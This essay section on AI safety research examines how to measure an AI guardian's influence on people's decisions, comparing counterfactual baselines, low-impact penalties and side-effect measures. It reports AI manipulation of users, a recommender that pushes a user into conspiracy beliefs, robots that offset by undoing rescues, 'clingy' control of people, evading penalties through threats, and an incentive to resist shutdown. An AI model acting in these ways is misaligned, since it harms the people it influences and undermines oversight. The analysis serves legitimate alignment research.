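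The AI had its largest effects on investment decisions. Both versions strengthened more views, reversed more views and persuaded more people to stake money on their chosen strategy than the cards did. On public policy, both versions changed more views and got more petition signatures than the cards, but not more donations. On supplements, the version told to manipulate reversed more views than the cards did, while the other version strengthened fewer views than the cards did.

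Manipulative techniques appeared in 30.3% of the model's policy messages when its instructions called for them and in 8.8% when they didn't. Yet the model often had similar effects on participants in both cases. An auditor who counted a guardian's manipulative messages would therefore learn little about how many decisions those messages changed.

A result of zero in this trial means that the AI did no better than one-sided cards. If the cards and the AI each change 30% of people's views compared with leaving them alone, the measured effect is zero. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on this baseline. In the supplement task, the cards were reviews from focus groups and were unusually persuasive, which could partly explain why the AI looked weak there.

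The trial provides little evidence about the effects of presence, because nobody in the AI groups could know about the model and ignore it, and nobody was left to decide without persuasion. As a cover story, participants in the investment and supplement tasks were told that they were testing an AI-powered platform. If the card readers were told this too, any effect of expecting an AI affected both them and the AI groups, so it cancelled out in the comparison.

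### Why a control group is not a world without AI

Control groups include people who already use AI. At the start of 2026, the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) put the number of people using leading AI systems every week at 700 million or more. Over half the population used them in some countries, but probably less than 10% did across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. However, J-PAL cites a Latin American survey in which about 92% of students used generative AI.

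Withholding an AI from participants in a trial doesn't stop them from using other AIs. *Does AI Change How Students Learn?*, a lecturer's account of a semester-long classroom experiment, compares a section that allowed AI with one that didn't. Exam results were nearly the same. However, students in both sections could and did use AI for their take-home essays, so the experiment compared more AI use with less.

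Not mentioning AI doesn't stop people from thinking about it either. Goergen and colleagues surveyed 1,421 applicants who had taken a game-based recruitment test without being told who or what would assess them. On average, the applicants suspected that an algorithm did most of the assessment, and those with stronger suspicions reported adjusting their behaviour slightly more. Such suspicions could affect other decisions. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (2025) reports that players in economic games made choices that lowered payoffs when they knew an AI was deciding for their partner. If everyone in a control group suspects an AI is involved, the group's results don't cleanly measure Y(0, 0).

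Even if an experimenter found people who had never heard of AI, their behaviour would show what a world without AI is like only if there were no interference between subjects, meaning that each person's outcome depends only on her own treatment. In symbols, Yᵢ(T₁, …, Tₙ) = Yᵢ(Tᵢ), where Tᵢ is 1 if person i receives the treatment and 0 otherwise. Black and colleagues explicitly assume this. The assumption could easily fail in Kentucky, where 83% of all claimants in the period faced the requirement. If those claimants took jobs that exempt claimants would otherwise have found, the exempt group stayed on benefits longer than it would have without the programme, and the trial overstated the effect.

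Dealing with an AI can also change how people treat each other afterward. *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which people who had dealt with an unfair algorithm became less willing to punish an unfair human who had no contact with it. Those experiments didn't include a fair algorithm for comparison, so contact with any algorithm might have had the same effect.

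In the rescue case, interference can hide the guardian's influence from a trial entirely. Suppose a lottery gives half of all laboratories the guardian's protection. As before, an insurer covers accidents and charges its expected loss, but now insurance is compulsory and the insurer can't tell which laboratories are protected. It therefore charges each of them 5, the average of 0 and 10. Every director still gains 8 − 5 = 3 by proceeding, so they all proceed. The trial finds no difference between the groups, so its estimate of the guardian's influence is zero. But with no guardian anywhere, the premium would be 10 and every director would decline. The guardian has changed all of their decisions, including those of the directors it doesn't protect.

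Interference can also exaggerate an effect. For example, a guardian might block a certain kind of project in half the world. If there were no guardian, 20 teams in each half would attempt one. If all the teams in the guarded half move to the other half, there would be 40 attempts there and none in the guarded half. This difference is twice the 20 attempts that each half would have had without a guardian.

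Comparing the same people before and after an AI arrives avoids the need for an untreated group, but it requires assuming no anticipation, meaning that the treatment has no effect on outcomes before it starts. This assumption would have failed in the Kentucky trial if the researchers had dated the treatment from the first workshop, because many of the people the programme affected had already left by then. Black and colleagues avoided the problem by counting the letter and the requirement as the treatment, and by comparing people who got the letter with people who didn't.

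That solution works when only the treated group learns of the treatment, and does so on a known day. Everyone would hear about a guardian, probably years before anyone switched it on. Students might give up engineering while the guardian was still being built, and teams might rush to finish projects it would later block. If 20 teams normally attempted such a project each year, and another 15 moved theirs up to the last year before the guardian, a comparison with that year would show attempts falling by 35, although the normal level was only 20.

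A global guardian would break both assumptions. Researchers could limit the damage from anticipation by using records from before anyone took the plan seriously, but that baseline would differ from the present in many other ways. Interference is harder to deal with. Researchers often contain it by randomising whole schools or towns, so that most of the people who affect one another receive the same treatment. If a guardian's existence changes insurance, careers and military planning everywhere, the only group large enough is the whole world, which leaves no control group.

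## Comparing with a world that has no AI

No control group can stand in for a world without the guardian, so somebody has to imagine that world. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, worked out in some detail how an AI could imagine a world without itself. They were writing about how to make it safe to give a very powerful AI a simple goal, such as making paperclips. They proposed penalising the AI for every important difference between the world with it and the world in which nobody had managed to switch it on.

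### A switch that might fail

The AI's overall goal in their proposal is

U = u − μR

where u measures how well the AI does its task, R is a penalty for its impact on the world, and μ sets how much the penalty counts. Armstrong and Levinstein put an upper limit on u, so that the AI can't make up for a huge impact by making a huge number of paperclips.

To calculate R, the AI has to estimate what the world would be like without it. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest switching the AI on with a signal sent along a wire that passes through something with a tiny chance of blocking it, such as an unstable gas. X is the event that the signal gets through, and not-X is the event that it is blocked. The AI compares how likely various states of the world are given X with how likely they are given not-X. The builders can make the chance of a blocked signal as small as they like, because a conditional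 probability such as P(war | not-X) doesn't depend on how likely not-X is. But the chance must be above zero, or the conditional probability would be undefined.

Compared atom by atom, no world with the AI running matches a world with it off. Armstrong and Levinstein deal with this by coarse-graining, which means choosing a long list of variables and treating two worlds as the same if they agree on all of them. Their examples include the air pressure in Dhaka, the rotational speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. They want millions or even billions of these variables, so that an AI couldn't take over the world without disturbing some of them. They leave out anything tied too closely to the switch, such as the AI's own electricity use. If V is one complete set of values for the variables, the penalty is

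R = max | P(V | X) − P(V | not-X) |

The maximum is over all possible sets of values, so R is the largest change in the probability of any one of them.

If the only variable is a yes-or-no decision, R equals the influence given by the general formula, with not-X as the baseline. With many variables, R can be far smaller than the usual distance between the two distributions, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. Suppose an AI moves the world from a million equally likely states to a million different ones, also equally likely. The usual distance is then 1, its maximum, but no state's probability has changed by more than one in a million, so R is 0.000001. R works well for detecting an AI that forces the world into one particular state, which is the danger Armstrong and Levinstein had in mind, but poorly for adding up a guardian's effects on millions of scattered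 decisions. They mention that softer versions of the formula could also work, and an auditor of a guardian would need one.

Armstrong and Levinstein also don't want the AI to count every consequence of what it does. In their example, an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. He gets apricots instead of biscuits, votes for Alice partly because of that, and Alice wins. They don't think this should count as a high impact, because many minor things could have swung such an election. R excludes this effect as long as nobody could have predicted which way the apricots would push him, since Alice's chance of winning is then the same given X as given not-X.

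This helps meet the requirement that a baseline not count everything as influence, but the result depends on who is predicting. An AI that understood the voter well enough to foresee the effect of the apricots would have to count the election as influence, while a less capable AI serving the same breakfast would not.

### What hiding the AI leaves out

Armstrong and Levinstein also recommend putting the AI in a sealed box to stop people from seeing whether it is on, so that its visible impact comes from its decisions and not from the mere fact that it exists. People usually propose boxes for a different purpose, which is to stop an AI from acting.

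That makes sense for their purpose, because they want the AI to choose actions with little impact, and it can't choose whether people have heard of it. They also worry that news that the AI had done anything at all might affect economic policy, philosophy and the future development of AI. The AI could then only choose between doing nothing and having a large impact.

For a non-interference clause, however, the box method doesn't capture the existence effect. Suppose the signal that switches on the guardian has a one in a million chance of failing, and the director in the rescue case can't tell whether it failed. She proceeds whether or not the signal worked, so the guardian's measured influence on her decision is 0, as it was when somebody secretly disabled it, but compared with a world where nobody ever built a guardian, its influence is 1.

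If the variables include accidents as well as decisions, R is 0.1 rather than zero. The director proceeds either way, but she never has an accident given X and has one 10% of the time given not-X. The whole 0.1 comes from the rescue, which is the guardian's job. If R were its penalty, the guardian would be penalized for saving her laboratory but not for changing her mind.

If a light on her wall shows whether the guardian is on, she proceeds when it is lit and declines when it is dark, so R changes to 1. Yet in the actual world, where the signal got through, she and the guardian both act exactly as they did without the light.

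Even with the light, not-X differs from a world where nobody built the guardian. Armstrong and Levinstein point out in a footnote that if the signal failed, people would probably try to switch the AI on again. A director who saw the light stay dark might wait a week for the repair and then run the experiment. By the end of the year, she would have run it whether or not the light had come on the first time, so a measure taken then would again give zero.

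### Five worlds without the AI

"A world without the AI" can therefore mean several things. The table shows what happens in the rescue and adviser cases under five versions of that world. In every version except the second, the people affected know that the AI is missing.

| World | Rescue case | Adviser case |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds the AI | Director declines | City keeps its engineers |
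| The builders never switch it on, but others think they did | Director proceeds | City lets engineers go until it asks a question and gets no reply |
| Somebody switches it off today | Director declines | City has no engineers and has to start again |
| One user loses it | That director declines and the others proceed | City gets a neighbouring city to ask the AI for it |
| Everyone loses it at once | All directors decline | Cities compete for the few engineers left |

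These worlds differ in how far people have already adapted to the AI and in how many other people have to adapt to losing it. The first difference matters much more for the city than for the director, who can change her plans overnight.

Suppose the city in the adviser case must choose between an unusual bridge design and a standard one. With the guardian's advice, it picks the unusual design with probability 0.6. If nobody had ever built the guardian, the city would still have its own engineers, who like unusual bridges, and the probability would be 0.8. If somebody switched the guardian off today, the council would have no engineers to advise it and would be cautious, so the probability would be 0.1. The guardian therefore makes the city less likely to pick the unusual design than if it had never existed, but more likely than if it were switched off today.

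Something similar may have happened in Polish clinics. In late 2021, four of them began using an AI on some days that marks possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) reports how often 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. They did so in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the AI arrived. In the three months after they had got used to it, the rate was 25.3% with the AI on and 22.4% with it off. The AI's estimated effect on detection is therefore a gain of 2.9 percentage points compared with having it off, but a loss of 3.1 points compared with the time before it arrived.

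Both figures are less solid than the fall from 28.4% to 22.4%, which was the main result. After adjusting for differences between patients, Budzyń and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the AI examinations and those done before the AI arrived. The fall might also have other causes. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations nearly doubled. Detection rates also fell most at the clinics where they had been highest at the start, which would happen if those high rates were partly due to luck.

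If the fall is real, it affects how to interpret earlier trials of these systems. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors in the comparison groups may have already lost some skill through using AI, which would make the AI look better than it was. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, replies that this is hard to support without checking whether those doctors in each trial had used AI before.

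A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors before they had an AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. They measured how often the doctors found a polyp at least 5 mm across. For experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3% before the AI and 27.2% after. For inexperienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but the change was not significant after adjusting for differences between patients. The later examinations came about 17 months after the earlier ones on average, so extra practice could have hidden some loss of skill.

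Pedersen and colleagues think their result may differ from the Polish one because the Polish doctors were still using the AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Any loss of skill might therefore be temporary, in which case the baseline would depend on how long the AI had been off.

Skills that people never learn are probably harder to get back. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, gave AI tutors to nearly a thousand high school maths students. An ordinary chatbot raised their grades on practice problems by 48%. When the researchers took it away, those students did 17% worse than students who had never had it. The experiment compares losing the AI with never having had it, but only over four 90-minute sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*.

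The effect also depended on how the AI behaved. A second tutor, which Bastani and colleagues designed to protect learning, raised practice grades by 127% and caused much less harm after they removed it. A guardian that explained its engineering advice might leave a city better able to manage alone than one that only gave answers.

The gap can widen with longer use. *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) analysed records of 26,811 Chinese students who took up AI at different times. Their monthly exam scores fell by 20% within six months. Their scores on high-stakes entrance exams also fell, but the full drop took about two years to appear. The comparison wasn't randomised, so it is weaker evidence about cause than the Bastani trial. But if the pattern is right, the result of switching an AI off depends heavily on how long people have had it.

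Comparing the city with one where the guardian is switched off today misses the guardian's influence on closing the engineering department, because the department closed before today. This is true however long the city has had the guardian.

### Losing it alone or together

An experiment that takes an AI away from one person doesn't change how everyone else behaves. If a single city loses access to the guardian, it can ask questions through its neighbour, so it still won't hire any engineers. The guardian then seems to have no influence on hiring, even though every city would start hiring engineers if they all lost access.

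A study of social media shows how much these two comparisons can differ. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023) asked more than 1,000 American college students to put a price on giving up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. The students first considered leaving alone, then leaving when others at their university had also been asked to leave. Finally, they said whether they would want all the participating students, including themselves, to leave together.

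Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) found in *Product market traps in social media* that TikTok users valued keeping their own access at $55 on average. The figure fell to $39 when fewer students on campus would be using TikTok. But the same users would have paid an average of $24 to have it switched off for everyone on their campus, including themselves. If we take these averages at face value, being the only one without TikTok is about $79 worse than nobody having it, because having it along with everyone else is already $24 worse and losing access alone adds another $55. Many users gave fear of missing out as their reason for staying.

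Some of this might have reflected a general dislike of technology companies or the way the researchers asked the question. To check, they ran the same experiment with navigation apps, where one person's use matters less to other people. Students still valued those apps even if everyone would lose them at once. The TikTok experiment was only about a campus, though, and most of the world would have kept using the app. A world where nobody had ever invented TikTok might be better or worse for these students than four weeks without it.

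These prices measure what people want, while the clause concerns what they decide. *Measuring Markets for Network Goods* (Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) comes closer by studying what people would use in place of TikTok. The experiment took place when the United States might have been about to ban the app. Other social apps gained more value for users when everybody would leave TikTok than when only one person would. In some cases, the two comparisons disagreed about which apps were substitutes for TikTok. Similarly, if only one city lost the guardian, it might turn to its neighbours. Watching that city would not show what people would do if the whole world lost the guardian, when they might turn to universities instead.

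### What else the world without a guardian would contain

A world where nobody built the guardian also contains every catastrophe the guardian would have prevented. Suppose a town council decides each year whether to hold a festival, and says yes with probability 0.9. Without the guardian, there would have been a 20% chance of a pandemic that made the festival impossible, so the probability of a yes would have been 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. By this measure, the guardian's influence on the festival is 0.9 − 0.72 = 0.18, even if nobody on the council thought about the guardian.

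Armstrong and Levinstein discuss a similar problem, in which an asteroid is heading for Earth and an AI with a strong enough penalty for impact wouldn't help to deflect it. They suggest using two AIs to aim a laser, with one working out the horizontal coordinate and the other the vertical one. Each AI is penalized only for its impact in worlds where the other is off. In those worlds the laser misses anyway, so supplying a correct coordinate has little impact. This works only if neither AI can find out that the other is on, and a guardian that has to watch the whole world for threats could hardly avoid finding out.

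Another of their methods suits a guardian better. Suppose an AI gives stock tips, and its owners announce that the advice was good if they multiply their money by ten within a year. The AI calculates its impact using only worlds where they make that announcement. It compares worlds where its own tips made the owners rich with worlds where they got rich from random tips by luck. Getting rich no longer counts as impact, but taking over the stock exchange still would. An auditor could do the same with a guardian, by comparing guarded worlds that had no catastrophe with unguarded worlds that avoided one by luck. The council holds the festival with probability 0.9 in both kinds of world, so the guardian's influence on it is zero.

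The comparison is biased because a world can escape catastrophe through its government's caution as well as by luck. Suppose that without a guardian, a government would run a dangerous programme with probability 0.5, and the programme would end in catastrophe half the time. The worlds without a catastrophe are all those where the government held back and half of those where it didn't. The government runs the programme in only a third of these worlds, so it looks more cautious than it would be without a guardian. If it would also run the programme half the time with a guardian, the auditor would report an influence of 0.17 where there was none.

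Armstrong and Levinstein also want the good outcome to be reasonably likely without the AI, so that the comparison isn't with a very unusual world. A guardian might fail this condition if it were badly needed. If almost every unguarded world ended in disaster, the few that didn't would probably be too unusual to show how people normally decide.

A different problem is that removing the AI might allow a rival to appear. Neyman's night watchman would stop people from building other superintelligences, so a world without the watchman might soon have another superintelligence. If that rival also rescued laboratories, the director would proceed in both worlds, and the guardian's measured influence on her would be zero. If the rival ran every laboratory itself, the guardian would score as highly influential because it let directors decide for themselves.

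An auditor could stipulate that nobody in the baseline world builds any such AI. This baseline would be a steadier standard, because the guardian's score wouldn't change whenever another company started or abandoned a project, though it would no longer be a forecast of what would have happened without the guardian.

After a few decades, the baseline world also has different people in it. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023), a review of proposals like Armstrong and Levinstein's, points out that lifting a finger can affect the weather enough to delay a conception by seconds, so that the parents have a genetically different child. If a guardian has been running for forty years, a director aged 35 would almost certainly not exist in a world where nobody had built the guardian, so there is no answer to what she would have decided without it.

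The formula for R would still produce a number, because Armstrong and Levinstein don't need every variable to make sense in every world. They would define the Shanghai closing numbers as the output of a certain wire, which might be blank if there were no stock exchange. But if the entry for the director's decision is "proceed" in one world and blank in the other, the formula gives the maximum difference whether or not the guardian emboldened her.

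Groups are easier to compare than individuals. Both worlds probably have laboratories, whoever runs them, so an auditor could estimate that the guardian had raised the share of laboratories running risky experiments from 20% to 70%. The auditor couldn't tell from this which of today's directors the guardian had emboldened. To judge its influence on one director, the auditor would have to start the comparison after her birth, and the baseline would then include everything the guardian had changed by then.

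### A random stand-in

Researchers who study recommender systems, the software that chooses what people see in a social media feed, have proposed a baseline that a company could run. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) wanted to separate the changes in taste that a recommender causes from those that would have happened without it. Ideally, they would compare its users with people who could take in all the available content and choose freely from it. Nobody can collect data on such people, so they approximated having no recommender by using one that picks content at random.

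Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users. A recommender trained to maximise long-term engagement pushed users' tastes towards one point, where their choices were more predictable. When its picks were scored by the tastes users would have developed under the random recommender, it got −1.09. A second version, trained to suit those tastes and users' initial tastes as well, scored 4.57, but engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28. The results show that a developer can build a baseline of this kind into an AI's training. They don't show how much real recommenders manipulate people, because the simulation was designed so that manipulation would increase engagement.

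Using a random recommender as the baseline removes the recommender's choice of content but keeps most of the effects of its presence. Users still have a feed to scroll through, their friends are still on the platform, and video makers still make videos for it. Someone who would have spent the evening at a club if the platform had never existed may well stay at home scrolling through a random feed.

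With a guardian, the difference between acting randomly and not existing could be even larger. Suppose the stand-in flips a coin whenever an accident begins and averts it on heads. If the director knows this, going ahead is worth 8 − 0.1 × 100 × 0.5 = 3 to her, so she proceeds, just as she does with a reliable guardian. The real guardian therefore has no influence on her when measured against this stand-in, although she would have declined if neither had existed. If the stand-in averted fewer than one accident in five, she would decline and the measured influence would be 1, so the result depends on the odds the auditor chooses.

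## Comparing with an AI that does nothing or follows its default policy

A stand-in for the AI can do nothing instead of acting at random. An idle AI is easier to imagine than a world where nobody built the AI, because history stays the same up to the moment the comparison starts. It is also easier to program. The programmer gives the AI a "no-op" action, which has the same effect as switching it off for one step, and the baseline AI always chooses that action.

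Most of the detailed work on this baseline dates from 2018 to 2020 and concerns robots that break things. An engineer who tells a robot to cross a room can't list everything it shouldn't knock over on the way, so researchers tried penalising it for changing the world at all. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, gave simulated robots a total reward at each step of

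r − β · d(s, s′)

where r is the reward for the task, s is the state of the world, s′ is the baseline state, d is the distance between them, and β sets how much the penalty counts. Their d measured how many other states had become harder to reach. To measure influence, d would compare people's decisions instead, but the choice of s′ causes the same trouble in both cases.

### Three baselines for a robot

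The simplest baseline s′ is the starting state, the world as it was when the AI began. But the world also changes without the AI. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' tests, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. Once he eats it, nobody can restore the starting state, so the robot receives a penalty. Robots trained with this baseline took the dish off the belt even though this didn't get them to their goal any faster, a behaviour known as interference.

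A guardian scored against the starting state would have a reason to keep everyone deciding as they did when it was switched on. It would also get the blame or credit for changes that people made by themselves. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, give an example in which people gradually improve a small simulated world. That world would be worth about 4.1 to the AI's designer if it stayed frozen at the moment an AI became available, and about 7.8 if people carried on without the AI. An AI that brought the value to 6 would look helpful compared with the starting state, although the value would have been higher without it.

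The initial-inaction baseline solves this by defining s′ as the state the world would be in now if the AI had done nothing since it started. The customer eats his sushi in this baseline too, so the robot has no reason to take it.

This baseline creates a different bad incentive, called offsetting. Suppose a vase is moving along a conveyor belt and will break when it reaches the end, and the robot earns a reward for taking it off. The vase breaks in the baseline, so an intact vase counts as a departure from it, and the robot is penalized at every step the vase stays intact. In the experiments, whenever taking the vase off the belt carried a penalty, the robot collected its reward and then put the vase back. A guardian with the same incentive might save a laboratory from an explosion and later arrange for it to explode.

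The harm from offsetting can grow with time. Naiff and Goel point out that people may have made decisions based on a change before the AI reverses it. If a guardian saved a town forty years ago and people have since moved there, removing the town to match the baseline would be far worse than never having saved it.

An AI might try to control what people do afterwards, even if it doesn't reverse anything it did itself. The AI researcher Alex Turner calls an AI "clingy" if it stops people, as well as itself, from having certain effects. Suppose an AI moves a vase within reach of a man who then decides to smash it. He couldn't have reached the vase if the AI had done nothing, so the AI is penalized for his choice and has a reason to stop him. Similarly, every vote in the rescued town would count as the guardian's influence, so the guardian could lower its score by preventing votes.

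Turner considered not holding the AI responsible for other people's choices. That removes the clinginess, but it lets the AI avoid penalties by persuading or threatening someone else into doing the damage. He became more pessimistic about finding a solution that avoids hard judgements about which kinds of influence are acceptable. This is a serious difficulty for a non-interference clause, because the clause is about other people's choices.

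Turner and two colleagues introduced the stepwise-inaction baseline, which restarts the comparison at every step. With this baseline, s′ is the state the world would be in if the AI had done nothing instead of taking its last action. The robot receives a penalty only once, when it takes the vase off the belt. After that, the baseline includes the vase on the floor, so the robot gains nothing by putting it back.

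However, the plain version of this baseline ignores delayed effects. *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Krakovna, posting as Vika, 2020) gives the example of a robot that drops a vase from a tall building. By the time the vase lands, it is already falling in the baseline too, so the robot receives no penalty for breaking it. The usual remedy is an inaction rollout. At each step, the programmer predicts what would follow if the AI did nothing from then on, starting once from the actual state and once from the baseline state. When the robot lets go of the vase, the vase breaks only in the prediction from the actual state, so the robot is penalized at that step.

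Rollouts penalize the AI for a delayed effect but give it no reason to prevent that effect later. If a robot has to open a front door to go shopping, the open door becomes part of the baseline, and the robot has no reason to close it on the way out. In another of Vika's examples, a car accelerates towards its destination with a red light and a pedestrian on the crossing ahead, and it will keep rolling if it does nothing. The car is penalized for the predicted collision when it accelerates, whether or not it brakes later. From then on, hitting the pedestrian is the default outcome, so the car gets no further penalty for it and would probably be penalized for stopping.

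The same problem could arise with the adviser. Suppose the guardian announces on Monday that it will answer any engineering question, and is penalized that day for the predicted closure of the city's engineering department. On Tuesday the baseline already includes the closure, so if the guardian then warned the council to keep its engineers, the warning would count as new influence.

### Attempts at repair

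Vika prefers to go back to initial inaction and change the reward instead. The robot would earn a reward in every state where the vase is intact, rather than once for taking it off the belt, so it would lose reward by putting it back. It would still have a reason to close doors and stop at red lights.

In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) raise several objections. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting might also make the robot ignore other damage that comes with a finished task. Many tasks, such as "prevent catastrophes", have no clear finish. An AI that keeps receiving reward after its task is done also has a reason to avoid being switched off. They conclude that offsetting is still an unsolved problem.

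Naiff and Goel suggest a compromise in which the AI plans over a limited period and compares its plan with doing nothing during that period. The AI would then tidy up after itself in the short run without trying to undo the distant past. This could suit a robot that has left a door open. But a city takes years to run down an engineering department, and if each period lasted a month, most of the decline would already be part of the baseline whenever a new period began.

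Armstrong, a co-author of the low-impact proposal, objected in a comment on Vika's post that the stepwise penalty is also dynamically inconsistent, meaning that the AI would give up some reward to restrict its own future choices. In his example, a robot is rewarded for reaching a blue button and penalized whenever its ability to reach a red button changes. The red button gives no reward, but the straight path to the blue button leads past it. If the robot first blocks itself from moving south for a while, the red button becomes equally hard to reach from every point on the path, and the robot can then take that path with almost no penalty.

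The robot has given up only a move it was never going to make. Similarly, a guardian scored on what it could do to people might lower its score by giving up a power it never meant to use, without treating anyone differently. Armstrong later traced the problem to penalties that depend on the AI's own options, and found that such penalties cause it under the other two baselines too. A measure based on people's actual decisions is therefore less vulnerable to this problem, though those decisions may also change in response to what the guardian gives up.

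### The rescue and deterrence cases

People know a guardian AI is there even when it does nothing, and that knowledge can affect their decisions. Vika treats doing nothing as analogous to never having been deployed. Lindner and colleagues note in a footnote that the two differ slightly, because an AI's mere presence can influence its environment. This difference hardly matters for a robot in a sushi restaurant, but in the rescue and deterrence cases it accounts for all of the AI's influence on the decision.

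When the director decides whether to run her experiment, no accident has begun and the guardian is doing nothing. Replacing its last action with a no-op changes nothing, so its stepwise influence on her decision is zero. If an accident begins, the guardian's rescue differs from a no-op, and the comparison includes the rescue's effects. With her laboratory saved, the director may run a second experiment, whereas she might have given up after losing 100. Stepwise inaction therefore measures the guardian's effect on her second decision but not on her first.

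In the deterrence case, the guardian never acts, so the stepwise baseline compares inaction with inaction at every step. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) adopts this baseline partly because it "ensures that not acting incurs zero penalty". That is sensible for a robot that might otherwise be penalized for things it didn't do, but it means the baseline can't detect deterrence by a guardian.

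With initial inaction, both decisions stay the same if the inaction is secret and reverse if it is announced in advance. The same is true of a switch-off. The table gives the guardian's influence on each decision.

| Baseline | Rescue case | Deterrence case |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state, from before anyone had heard of the guardian | 1 | 1 |
| Stepwise inaction | 0 | 0 |
| Inaction from the start, in secret | 0 | 0 |
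| Inaction from the start, announced in advance | 1 | 1 |
| A default policy of rescuing and blocking | 0 | 0 |

Comparing with the starting state gives the right answer here only because nothing else has changed. If the experiment had become safer for an unrelated reason and the director had gone ahead because of that, the score would still be 1.

Announced inaction is the best of these for detecting existence effects, but people have to believe the announcement. Suppose the director thinks there is a 30% chance that the guardian would break its word and save her. That is above her threshold of 20%, so she proceeds in the baseline too, and the measured influence falls back to zero. A guardian with a reputation for kindness would find it harder to convince people that it wouldn't step in.

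### Natural evolution and its limits

Carroll and colleagues apply the inaction baseline to people's preferences. In their model, each person has a cognitive state made up of anything that affects how they judge the AI's actions, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. The AI's actions can change this state. The natural reward evolution is the probability of each possible sequence of cognitive states if the AI always takes the no-op. Carroll and colleagues say an AI influences a person if its policy changes any of these probabilities.

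Their main example is an AI that can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. In his natural state, Bob rates being shown one at −100. Seeing one turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates each further one at +100. If the AI stops, he returns to his natural state. Suppose the AI tries to maximise the sum of the ratings Bob gives at each step, and doing nothing is worth 0. Showing him conspiracy theories at every one of H steps gives a total of −100 + 100 × (H − 1), or 100 × (H − 2). The total is positive from the third step on and reaches 800 after ten. The AI therefore turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, which he would never have wanted beforehand.

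Measuring against inaction shows that the AI has influenced Bob, but not that the influence was bad. Carroll and colleagues note that the same numbers can also describe influence that seems desirable. For example, they could describe a man whom the AI nags to exercise, and who hates exercising on the first day but enjoys it from then on.

They then test whether the natural evolution could guide what an AI should do. One objective, which they call natural shifts, scores each moment by the preferences the person would have had then if the AI had done nothing. This protects Bob, because if he had never seen a conspiracy theory, he wouldn't want to see one. But it fails Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet. Left alone, he would keep that ambition without pursuing it. An AI that scores his life by that ambition will push him into poetry. Once he is a poet he hates it, so the AI has changed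 his preferences away from their natural course and made him miserable.

A stricter objective lets the AI please people only in ways that leave the natural evolution of their preferences unchanged. This rules out influence by definition, but in most of the examples that Carroll and colleagues examined, the only policy it allowed was to do nothing.

Carroll and colleagues' own proposal allows influence that is unambiguously desirable. A policy passes if every version of the person that the AI could bring about would rate it at least as highly as inaction. Among the policies that pass, the AI must choose one that can't be improved for one version without making it worse for another. Bob's natural self would rate the conspiracy theories below inaction, so inaction is again the only policy that passes. Kanwal and Tran (2026) object in *Constructive Alignment* that the rule would probably often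 recommend inaction in real situations too. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this, and suggest that if no action is unambiguously good, developers should ask whether to build the system.

A guardian would have even more trouble passing such a test. Carroll and colleagues think their model could be adapted to groups, and a natural extension would give every member a veto. But the team in the deterrence case is 4 worse off with the guardian than without it, so it would veto the guardian, as would anyone planning an invasion.

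Carroll and colleagues admit that it is hard in practice to say what "doing nothing" means for a given system. They defend this baseline as a tool for theoretical analysis, and advise more caution about influence where inaction is especially hard to define.

Carroll and colleagues' baseline can also miss a guardian's influence. They describe the baseline as the absence of the system, but they model it as a system that takes no action. In the model, people's cognitive states respond to what the AI does, not to what it would do. A guardian that deters everyone takes no action at any step, just like the baseline, so its influence is zero by definition. An analyst could fix this by including people's knowledge of the guardian's policy in the model and changing that knowledge in the baseline.

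Marklund and colleagues represent absence more directly. They give the world a separate set of probabilities for how it changes when nobody deploys the AI, instead of adding a no-op. These probabilities could allow for a director who knows that no one will save her. But they apply only from the moment the AI becomes available, so the baseline still includes anything people did earlier in anticipation. Marklund and colleagues also use their baseline to judge how good an outcome is, rather than what people decide.

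### When every driver stops driving

In an online exchange, Krakovna suggested that stepwise inaction was the natural way to measure one person's impact on another. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied with an example about traffic. If each driver's baseline is to do nothing from this moment on, the comparison is with a road full of drivers who have just fallen unconscious, causing crashes everywhere and an enormous traffic jam. By this measure, other drivers constantly have a huge impact on you just by continuing to drive.

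Krakovna agreed that the stepwise version had problems and proposed comparing with drivers who had never left their garages. Shah answered that the roads would then be permanently empty, so you would constantly feel the impact of not being able to drive at 120 miles per hour. He also asked when a person's inaction should begin. Unlike a simulated robot's run, a human life has no obvious point at which to start the comparison.

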